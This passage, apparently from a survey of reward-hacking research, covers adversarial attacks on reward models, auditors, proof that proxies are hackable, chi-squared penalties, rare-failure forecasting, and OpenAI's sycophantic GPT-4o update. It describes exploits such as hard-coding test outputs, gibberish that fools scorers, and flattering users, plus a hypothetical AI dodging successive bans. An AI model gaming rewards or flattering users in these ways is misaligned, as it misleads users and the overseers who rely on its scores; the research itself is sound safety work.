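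Suppose all five members of an ensemble score one answer 8 and another 4. If the true qualities are 8 and 4, the ensemble makes no errors and picks the better answer. If they are 4 and 8, every member overrates the first answer by 4 and underrates the second by 4, so the ensemble picks the worse answer. In both cases, the members agree perfectly and their errors average zero. A sixth member with the same errors would also score the answers 8 and 4.

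The result means that detecting shared errors requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as a person's judgement, a program that checks the answer or a reward model with a different origin.

The outside measure will usually have errors too. If a researcher estimates each member's error by subtracting a noisy measure of quality from its score, the same noise enters every estimate and looks like an error the members share. Suppose the true variance of the ensemble's mean error is 0.6 and the outside measure has independent noise with a variance of 0.4. The researcher will calculate a variance of 1.0 and think the ensemble is worse than it is. This may have affected the effective size of 1.5 that Afrin and Shihab measured, since they used another learned model as their standard.

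The remedy is to use two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The researcher estimates the ensemble's error against each measure and calculates the covariance of the two estimates. The noise in the two measures is unrelated, so it averages out and leaves 0.6. In simulations where the true figure was 0.625, this method came within 0.002 at every noise level tested.

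Finding two such measures is harder in practice. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining measures that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate reward model, because two similar language models could share errors with each other or with the ensemble. When they compared two outside reward models from different families, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the two must therefore measure quality poorly on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answers.

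The method also needs a lot of data to guarantee anything. On the maths problems, where a program supplied one of the two measures, Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of answers to calculate an upper limit on the ensemble's error. In all 855 cases they examined, the limit was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs. A developer can look for shared errors with far less data by having people read the answers that every member scores highly. Researchers found the doubled summaries and the long runs of lists in much this way, by reading what the trained policies had written.

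## Adversarial search for flaws in learned reward models

A developer can check a suspected exploit of a test suite by running it alongside the reference solution, but reward models score essays, advice and summaries, which have no reference solution. An attacker that searches only for high scores will find some answers that score well because they are good, so it needs a second sign that an answer is bad. This sign must be practical to check many thousands of times, which rules out asking people.

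Training a policy longer against a reward model doesn't reliably expose the reward model's flaws. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies for three times as long as was optimal, then used the policies' answers as attacks on three leading reward models. People agreed in only 18 to 24 percent of cases that the attacking answer was worse than the one it beat. In a related experiment, many of the over-trained policy's answers were good apart from minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

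### Using a second reward model

Bukharin and colleagues' own method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to recognise bad answers. A language model learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target model scores highly and the second model scores very low. For an answer y to a prompt x, the attacker's reward is

- R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and
- R₁(x, y) minus a large constant otherwise.

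R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant ensures that an answer below the threshold always receives a lower reward than one above it.

The weight λ is large, between 8 and 12 in the experiments, because disagreement alone is a poor sign of a bad answer. Suppose one answer scores 5 with the target and 2 with the second model, while another scores 1 and −2. The models' scores differ by 3 points in both cases, but both models rate the first answer well. With λ at 10, the first answer gets a reward of 5 − 20 = −15 and the second gets 1 + 20 = 21, so the attacker learns to write answers like the second.

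A filter then keeps only the answers that pass the threshold and whose R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. The filter is this strict because disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much greater. The weak correlation among ordinary answers is consistent with the disappointing attempts to use disagreement to choose what to label.

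Bukharin and colleagues first tested the attack using a gold model in place of human judgement. They counted an attack as successful only if the target scored the answer above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attack succeeded on 93 percent of training prompts and on all the test prompts, whereas replacing words with synonyms never succeeded. On the training prompts, the rate fell to 73 percent without the filter and to 16 percent with equal weights on the two models. It fell to zero without the threshold, probably because the attacker could then get a high reward for answers that both models scored low.

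They then attacked three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. The table shows the percentage of attacks in which the judge considered the target's preferred answer worse. People judged about 50 attacks on each model.

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
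| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The exploits were surprisingly crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model favored long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model favored answers without punctuation. Llama 405B, acting as a judge, missed most of the successful attacks on the 70B model. Both models belong to the Llama family, so they may share some errors, although the experiment didn't test this.

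To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and an answer found by the attack marked as rejected. They didn't pay anyone to label these pairs. They then trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it and added the new exploits to the data. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual before their quality fell. In the gold-model experiment, however, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the repair mainly makes training less sensitive to when it stops. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed (84.0 percent, compared with 83.3). The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Using more than about 1,000 attacks made the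 resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

The attack's failure after two rounds is weak evidence of general robustness, because the same procedure had produced the training examples. The longer period of improvement is better evidence, because those policies were optimized for high scores rather than for disagreement between two particular models.

Adv-RM also can't find errors that both models share, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If both models overrate an answer, R₂ is high and the attacker's reward is low, so the search avoids that answer. It would be unlikely to report the doubled summaries or the long runs of lists that every member of an ensemble overrated. Adv-RM's attacks also rarely worked on reward models other than the target, as we would expect from a search for mistakes that only one model makes.

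### Auditing the reward model's internal activity

A reward model reduces its internal activity to a single score, and that activity may contain signs of an exploit that the score doesn't reflect. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against a fixed reward model. The hacker is a language model that writes answers. The auditor is a small neural network that takes the reward model's last layer before the score as input and estimates the probability, A, that the answer deserves its score.

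The hacker's objective is

R(x, y) + λ log A(x, y) − β KL.

The first term is the reward model's score, so the hacker gains from any answer that scores highly. The second is a penalty that grows as the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine falls. With λ at 0.5, the setting in the main experiments, the penalty is 0.05 when that estimate is 90 percent and 2.3 when it is 1 percent. The third is the usual KL penalty, which here keeps the hacker from producing nonsense.

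The auditor learns from examples of genuine answers and exploits. The genuine answers are ones that people preferred, and Beigi and colleagues also checked them against a measure of success for each task. The exploits come from the hacker, but some of the hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so the method ranks all the high-scoring answers by (1 − C) × G and uses those with high values as exploits.

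G is how far the hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the hacker's answer matches the preferred answer in the direction it differs from the rejected one inside the reward model. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 3 and the hacker's answer 7, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the hacker's answer improves on the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred answer does, and its suspicion value is 0.2. If C is 0.1, the value is 1.8.

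The hacker and auditor models train in turns. After a warm-up period, the auditor updates only when the hacker is evading detection, and it continues to train on up to 1,000 earlier exploits that were hard for it to detect.

In the second stage, the auditor stays fixed while a new policy trains on the reward R × A^γ. With γ at 2, an answer with a score of 0.9 keeps 0.71 if A is 0.89, but only 0.04 if A is 0.21. These were the auditor's average estimates for 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that the reward model scored almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89. (The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

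Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three known exploits: *sycophancy*, which means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees; writing overlong summaries; and gaming visible code tests, for example by hard-coding their expected outputs. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show usefulness, measured by a helpfulness score from the sycophancy experiment and the percentage of programs that passed hidden tests.

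| Training method | Sycophancy (%) | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) | Helpfulness | Hidden tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 | 44.8 | 31.6 |
| Reward model alone | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 | 79.2 | 37.1 |
| With KL penalty | 53.8 | 261 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 34.8 |
| Reward-model ensemble | 49.8 | 219 | 40.6 | 66.9 | 36.5 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 198 | 36.4 | 72.8 | 37.3 |
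| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 | 70.4 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 | 78.6 | 38.4 |

The auditor reduced all three exploits more than the other defences did, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Results were similar for two other models of about the same size. The most informative comparison is with retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers, because both methods use the same attacks. Retraining on these answers worked better than retraining on Adv-RM's, but the auditor reduced code gaming by a further 13.9 percentage points. Beigi and colleagues attribute the auditor's advantage to checking each answer throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually learn to exploit a reward model that is repaired only once.

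The researchers didn't train a new hacker against the finished auditor. They argue that the auditor can stay fixed because it has already faced a model trying to evade it, and ordinary training puts less pressure on it. The second-stage policy partly tests this argument, since it gains from any exploit the auditor misses. Its rate of code gaming rose from 3.8 to 18.4 percent, so the auditor did miss some exploits.

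Protection against unfamiliar exploits depends on how similar they are to the ones in training. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected overlong summaries fairly well, and vice versa. Given one genuine answer and one exploit, they ranked the genuine one higher about 75 to 77 percent of the time. When either the training exploits or the test exploits involved code, the figure was only 55 to 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Exploits spread more easily than the ability to detect them. Training a model only to game code tests also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent.

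An error shared by the raters, the reward model and the auditor is still hard to detect. If raters preferred flattering answers, the auditor would be trained on them as genuine examples, and the direction from rejected to preferred answers would point towards flattery. Checking the genuine examples against facts helps with sycophancy about factual questions, but for advice or creative writing there may be nothing to check against. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss exploits that follow the preference direction or come from faulty preference data. The method also needs access to the reward model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can only query.

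### Changing the words and keeping the content

Another approach starts with a pair of answers that people have already ranked and changes both in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking. If the reward model reverses its ranking, it was relying on something other than quality. The human ranking of the original pair serves as the standard, so this approach doesn't need a second model.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to pairs from RewardBench. Some were paraphrases or typing errors, and others added quotation marks or meaningless phrases. In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct answer appeared in a box and every wrong one under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost first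 place under 18 of the 28 changes, so RewardBench was also an unreliable guide to which model was best.

Penalising a reward model during training for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently can make it more robust to altered inputs. In one experiment, the penalty reduced the average loss of accuracy on altered inputs from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points for ordinary conversations, and from 20.7 to 15.8 points for reasoning. Most of the alterations were not paraphrases, so the improvement extended to kinds of changes the model had not been trained on. However, accuracy on the original conversations fell from 93.6 to 90.5 percent. When this model and an ordinary reward model each picked the best of 64 answers, or chose answers for further training, a language-model judge preferred the results from the model trained with the penalty in up to 59 percent of comparisons.

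Wu and colleagues designed their changes by hand without looking at any particular reward model, and they expect a learned attack to do more damage. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests something closer to a learned attack. Its method finds the words with the most influence on the score, has GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, and repeats this until the model's preference flips. A simpler attack adds a sentence to the worse answer calling it helpful and safe, and one to the better answer warning that it may be harmful. This is a less convincing test, since a reader might also mark down a good answer that describes itself as misleading.

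The experimenters then trained a small correction that adjusts the score based on features of the reward model's internal activity. On a set of harmlessness questions, the correction restored the right preference in 81 to 100 percent of cases with added sentences but only 21 to 65 percent of cases with targeted paraphrases, depending on the reward model. A stock sentence probably affects the internal activity in a similar way each time, whereas the paraphrases change different words in every answer.

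Rewording an input can reveal that a reward model is inconsistent, but it misses errors that persist across wordings. For example, a model that overrates a confident false claim may overrate the paraphrase by the same amount. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which rewords the instructions given to reward models that judge robots, finds that a model can be stable under paraphrase and still be systematically wrong.

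The opposite test keeps the style constant and makes the content worse. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, lawyers drafted or revised the good answers, a language model introduced one flaw into each without changing its length or structure, and law students reviewed the results. A reward model can't use length or polish to identify the better answer in these pairs.

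Eight reward models chose the good answer between 67.5 and 84.1 percent of the time on average, but each did poorly on at least one of the 13 kinds of flaw. The removal of appropriate caveats was one of the flaws they handled worst. A 3-billion-parameter model chose the answer with its caveats intact only 21 percent of the time, far below chance. Training a policy on that model would strongly reward it for sounding more certain than is justified.

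Liu and colleagues repair such flaws without retraining. A reward model of this type calculates its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last layer. Using pairs of answers that the model ranked wrongly, they measure how these numbers change, on average, from the good answer to the flawed one. They adjust the weights so that a change in that direction has less effect on the score. Across the eight models, this raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw by 15 to 36 percentage points. Accuracy on other kinds changed by between −2 and +4 points, so the repair mostly fixed only the kinds of flaw found in the pairs used to make it.

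Two later methods search for the relevant features automatically. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six possible exploits from just 50 pairs of scored answers, then used them to create training data for repairing the reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) also edits the final weights, but it first ranks features such as length and confidence by their influence on the scores in each new dataset. It improved results on three benchmarks by 6.9 to 18.0 points on average. Such methods could save developers from guessing which features matter, but they may miss a feature that is rare in the available answers until a policy starts to exploit it.

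### Attacks that the repair did not cover

Researchers can test whether a repair works more generally by attacking the repaired model in a different way. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) does this with reward models and search-ranking models. Some of the attacks make small edits to a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. Others insert an unrelated sentence into a good answer, which should never raise its score. These tests don't need another reward model to identify bad answers, because the edits are unlikely to make a bad answer good.

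Tamber and colleagues found that training a reward model against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, while combining several kinds worked better. Policies trained on reward models hardened with the combination showed less reward hacking. The researchers also point out that the Adv-RM experiments did not test the repaired models against standard attacks.

In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, training on paraphrases gave only limited protection, which seems to conflict with the results from reWordBench. The attacks probably explain much of the difference. Each change in reWordBench is fixed in advance, whereas Tamber and colleagues run searches that try up to 256 edits at a time, keep those that raise the score most, and continue for up to 512 steps. They warn that a model can look more robust than it is when the attacker has a smaller budget. A policy in training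 also adapts to the score over many steps, so the stronger search is the more relevant test.

An attacker can also be restricted to answers that are certain to be bad. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) scrambles everything the attacking model writes before the reward model scores it, and trains the attacker on the score alone. The attack was tested on a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. In the two versions of the attack, 97.6 and 100 percent of the gibberish answers scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random strings of tokens scored very low, so the reward model overrates particular patterns that the search found, not gibberish in general.

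Kwa and colleagues found little to worry about when they searched two older reward models for high-scoring strings. Zhang and colleagues' result differed because of their stronger search, their different model, or both. Ordinary training is less likely to reach the answers they found, because it starts from readable text and usually includes a KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues left out.

Because this attack doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, it could in principle find errors that several of them share. Gibberish, for example, is a bad answer even if every model scores it highly. But the attack can find these shared errors only with answers constructed to be obviously bad. A fluent, confident answer with its caveats removed doesn't look bad, so someone still has to know enough about the subject to notice what is missing.

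## The limits of anticipation, and what can be done about cases nobody listed

Checks, attackers and second reward models can show that an objective has an edge case, but can't show that it has no others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that, on a strict definition of safety, developers can almost never avoid this problem by writing a proxy that is simpler than the intended goal and never favours the wrong behaviour.

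### Hackable proxies

A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is a policy's expected total under the proxy and J₂ its expected total under the true reward. Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the outcome worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the robot's reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable because the robot can raise its score only by cleaning at least one more rewarded room, and the most it can give up is the kitchen, which is worth no more than the room it gained.

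Now suppose the reward covers only the attic. This proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises its score from 0 to 1, while the true value of its work falls from 2 to 1.

Small differences in what the owner wants can also determine whether a reward is hackable. A reward of 1 for each room cleaned is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 rather than 1) but is worth less (2.5 rather than 3).

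In these examples, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen becomes hackable. One robot might always clean just the kitchen, while another cleans the attic on half of all days and otherwise does nothing. The proxy scores the first robot 0 and the second 0.5, although the first robot's work is worth 1 and the second's is worth 0.5.

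Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. By acting at random, a policy can adjust these frequencies slightly in any possible direction. Outside those two cases, the weights differ in such a way that some small adjustment raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

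The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, for which there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward without being useless.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a hackable proxy is "arguably too strict". A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and no training process would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. A proxy can technically violate the definition by giving a low score to complicated behaviour that would be very valuable, but they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small losses or consider how likely training is to reach each policy.

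The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on the proxy alone, but it doesn't predict how often optimisation will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and should validate a trained policy before using it.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the strict definition unrealistic. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches their goal for the kind of behaviour they have in mind. They therefore define reward hacking relative to a *base policy* from which optimisation starts, such as typical human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking has occurred if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the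 base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when cars drive roughly as people do. When average speed was optimised, however, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars stuck on the slip roads waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road permanently, so the correlation in ordinary traffic was almost no guide to what would happen if cars did.

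Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward that a new policy gains over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. The χ² divergence measures how unusual the new policy's behaviour is compared with the base policy's. It is calculated from the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy. The divergence is the average of these ratios, weighted by how often the new policy takes each action, minus 1.

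Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy score rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. If half of a policy's actions are of a kind the base policy takes once in a million actions, χ² is about 250,000. The proxy score would then need to rise by more than 300 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement, and the theorem doesn't apply if the base policy never takes such actions.

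El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that a developer can infer little from a high correlation alone about how hard it is safe to optimise. This result is more informative because it also accounts for how far the policy has moved.

The theorem suggests penalising χ² during training. The usual penalty uses the KL divergence to compare the two policies' choices of action. The χ² penalty grows much more steeply for very unusual behaviour, and it compares the situations the policies get into as well as their actions. Comparing situations mattered in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy favoured cheap treatment. A policy could give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

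The table shows the true reward in three simulations, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
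| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In traffic and glucose control, the χ² penalty achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 11 percent, possibly because the best policies there are very different from the base policy. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer couldn't identify without access to the true reward. For a language model, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, the χ² penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty (16.94 compared with 16.81, from a starting point of 16.37).

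This approach doesn't need a list of edge cases, but it requires a base policy that is already acceptable and a reasonable estimate of r. A developer could get that estimate by having people judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

### Patching one exploit at a time

Developers who discover an exploit often just forbid it. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that this is likely to fail repeatedly. A search finds an exploit because it scores well, and similar strategies probably score well for the same reason. When a penalty rules out the exploit, the next-best option is therefore likely to be the most similar strategy that avoids the penalty.

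The article describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that isn't on the banned list. After the programmers ban the forcible use of any such drug, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and later to run advertisements that persuade people to take it voluntarily. Each patch appears to work until the system can find another option, so good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the problem is solved.

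The argument doesn't apply to every system. A designer who bans the centre square in noughts and crosses can check all the other moves. Chess has far too many moves to check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to patch its goal. Patching becomes endless when the domain is too complicated to search exhaustively and the objective doesn't fully specify what people want.

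An early example comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame. It found that using warships as fuel tenders was an advantage, because they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament's directors changed the rules for 1982 to make swapping slower. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't slow down the fleet.

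Patching can still be worthwhile, as Zeng and colleagues' repeated repairs to tests showed. But the Arbital article's argument applies to the patches developers already add to tests and reward models, as well as to an advanced system built entirely to maximise a simple goal minus a list of penalties. One commenter on the article doubts that anyone would build such a system, because the design looks doomed, and the commenter may be right.

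A more hopeful possibility is that a system could learn what a set of patches has in common. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner forbids that too. If the robot treats these bans as examples rather than a complete list, it could infer that it shouldn't break vases of any colour. Ideally, it would also infer other prohibitions that nobody had thought to mention.

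This works for vases because the rule the owner intended is simpler than a list of colours. In other cases, the simplest rule that fits the examples is the wrong one. For example, if a person signals disapproval by pressing a button, the rule "prevent the person from pressing the button" fits every example.

Experiments suggest that current systems can generalise from patches, but not very far. A warning about leaked information kept most models away from Roth and colleagues' planted files, but the auditors that Beigi and colleagues trained on sycophancy were little help against gamed code tests.

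### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Another approach is to test a system on a large random sample of its intended uses. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 uses and finds no failures. If the system's failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. The developer can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3 percent. A system with that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure.

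Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small sample by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. Even if its first answer is harmless, there may be a one-in-a-million chance that it answers harmfully. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a particular behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They then work out how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts:

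1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in a typical 100 has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of eliciting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has halved. If this pattern continues, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 would have a 10⁻² chance and the riskiest in 100,000 a 10⁻¹ chance. A test that collected one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find nothing. But if users sent 100,000 prompts, at least one of those prompts would have a one-in-ten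 chance of eliciting a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts are more useful for spotting a likely problem than for estimating its size. The method also uses only the ten riskiest prompts, which makes a forecast sensitive to which prompts are in the sample.

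Someone also has to name the behaviour before the method can forecast it. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. The method can therefore predict that a known kind of failure will appear after release, but it can't identify a kind nobody has considered.

Both the 0.3 percent limit and the forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tests. A search for high scores breaks this assumption. Suppose one output in a million contains a flaw that gives it a higher score than any sound output. A tester who examines 1,000 random outputs has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing one. A developer who generates a million outputs and keeps the one with the highest score has a 63 percent chance of keeping a flawed one. Training can produce a flawed output in fewer attempts, because each update makes outputs like the high-scoring ones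 more common.

People who deliberately look for failures cause the same problem. Jones and colleagues tested misuse only by attackers who don't adapt their prompts to the model's answers. In Rajan's audit of coding tests, a stronger model found exploits in more than twice as many tasks as a weaker one, which suggests how much the attacker matters.

### The GPT-4o update

Sometimes developers know about a kind of failure and still release a system that has it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for example for people's mental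 health.

OpenAI traced the sycophancy to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the company's review, this signal weakened the influence of other reward models that had kept sycophancy under control.

Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Users rated the new version well. Some of OpenAI's own testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", although OpenAI had asked them to concentrate on tone and style and hadn't mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the A/B test results. Coinlive, a less authoritative source, reports that OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but hadn't flagged it for internal testing and had no specific way to track it.

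The positive A/B tests were weaker evidence than they may have seemed, because they measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up reward: whether users liked the model's answers. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both. The tests and the reward could therefore share an error, and Afrin and Shihab prove that agreement between scorers can't reveal an error they share. The testers' unease came from a different kind of judgement, so it deserved more weight than its vagueness might suggest.

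OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the omitted-variable model, the new reward gave more weight to immediate approval and omitted whether the answers served people well later. More random testing probably wouldn't have helped, because the behaviour wasn't rare. Users noticed it within days, but nobody had measured it beforehand.

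OpenAI planned to add sycophancy tests to its safety review and, according to Coinlive, to block the release of any model that failed them. This should make the same failure less likely, but because the tests cover only sycophancy, they offer little protection against other harmful traits that users approve of in the short term.

### Revising the objective as the world changes

OpenAI limited the harm by changing course once the results were visible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse when regular corrections like this are enough to keep an incomplete objective safe. In their extended model, a person checks the state of the world at fixed intervals and then gives the robot a new proxy, leaves the current one in place or switches the robot off. Each proxy can still include only some of the attributes people care about.

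Their rule is to include the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the utility people gain per unit of resources devoted to them. Under the sum-of-squares budget in their recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the starting state of (1, 1, 7, 7), advertising revenue and engagement quality each have a sensitivity of 0.5, while content diversity and community well-being each have about 0.07, so revenue and engagement are the right attributes to optimise at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, which is why going further with the same proxy lowers utility.

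Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close enough to the current state, any gain in a proxy chosen this way is also a gain in utility. People can then repeat the process with a new proxy. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes fixed, people can do better by selecting the most and the least sensitive attributes each time.

In the example, the designers might first select revenue and diversity. The system can move these from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5 without using more of the budget, since 1² + 7² = 5² + 5². This raises utility from 16 to 18. Doing the same with engagement quality and well-being raises it to 20, the highest possible value. Under the paper's assumptions, repeating this procedure always leads to the best state. It also gives the system more room to improve than holding attributes fixed under a single proxy, which left it almost none.

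These results depend on the robot not wasting resources, so it may reduce diversity only if doing so increases revenue. Without that assumption, the only way to guarantee that utility doesn't fall is to switch the robot off at once. The results also require that the robot change the world slowly relative to how often people revise the proxy, and that it not interfere with the revisions.

The hardest requirement to meet is knowing which attributes currently matter most, including any that can't be written into the proxy. Instead of listing bad outcomes in advance, people have to notice what is becoming scarce. Users of GPT-4o could do this within days because flattery is easy to see. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so it could decline through many revisions before anyone corrected the proxy.

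### Auditing selected outputs during training

Developers can also correct a policy during training by checking some of its outputs more carefully. They might use a cheap verifier to reward every program a model writes and run a full test suite on only some of those that pass. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why some outside check is necessary. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards from a verifier.)

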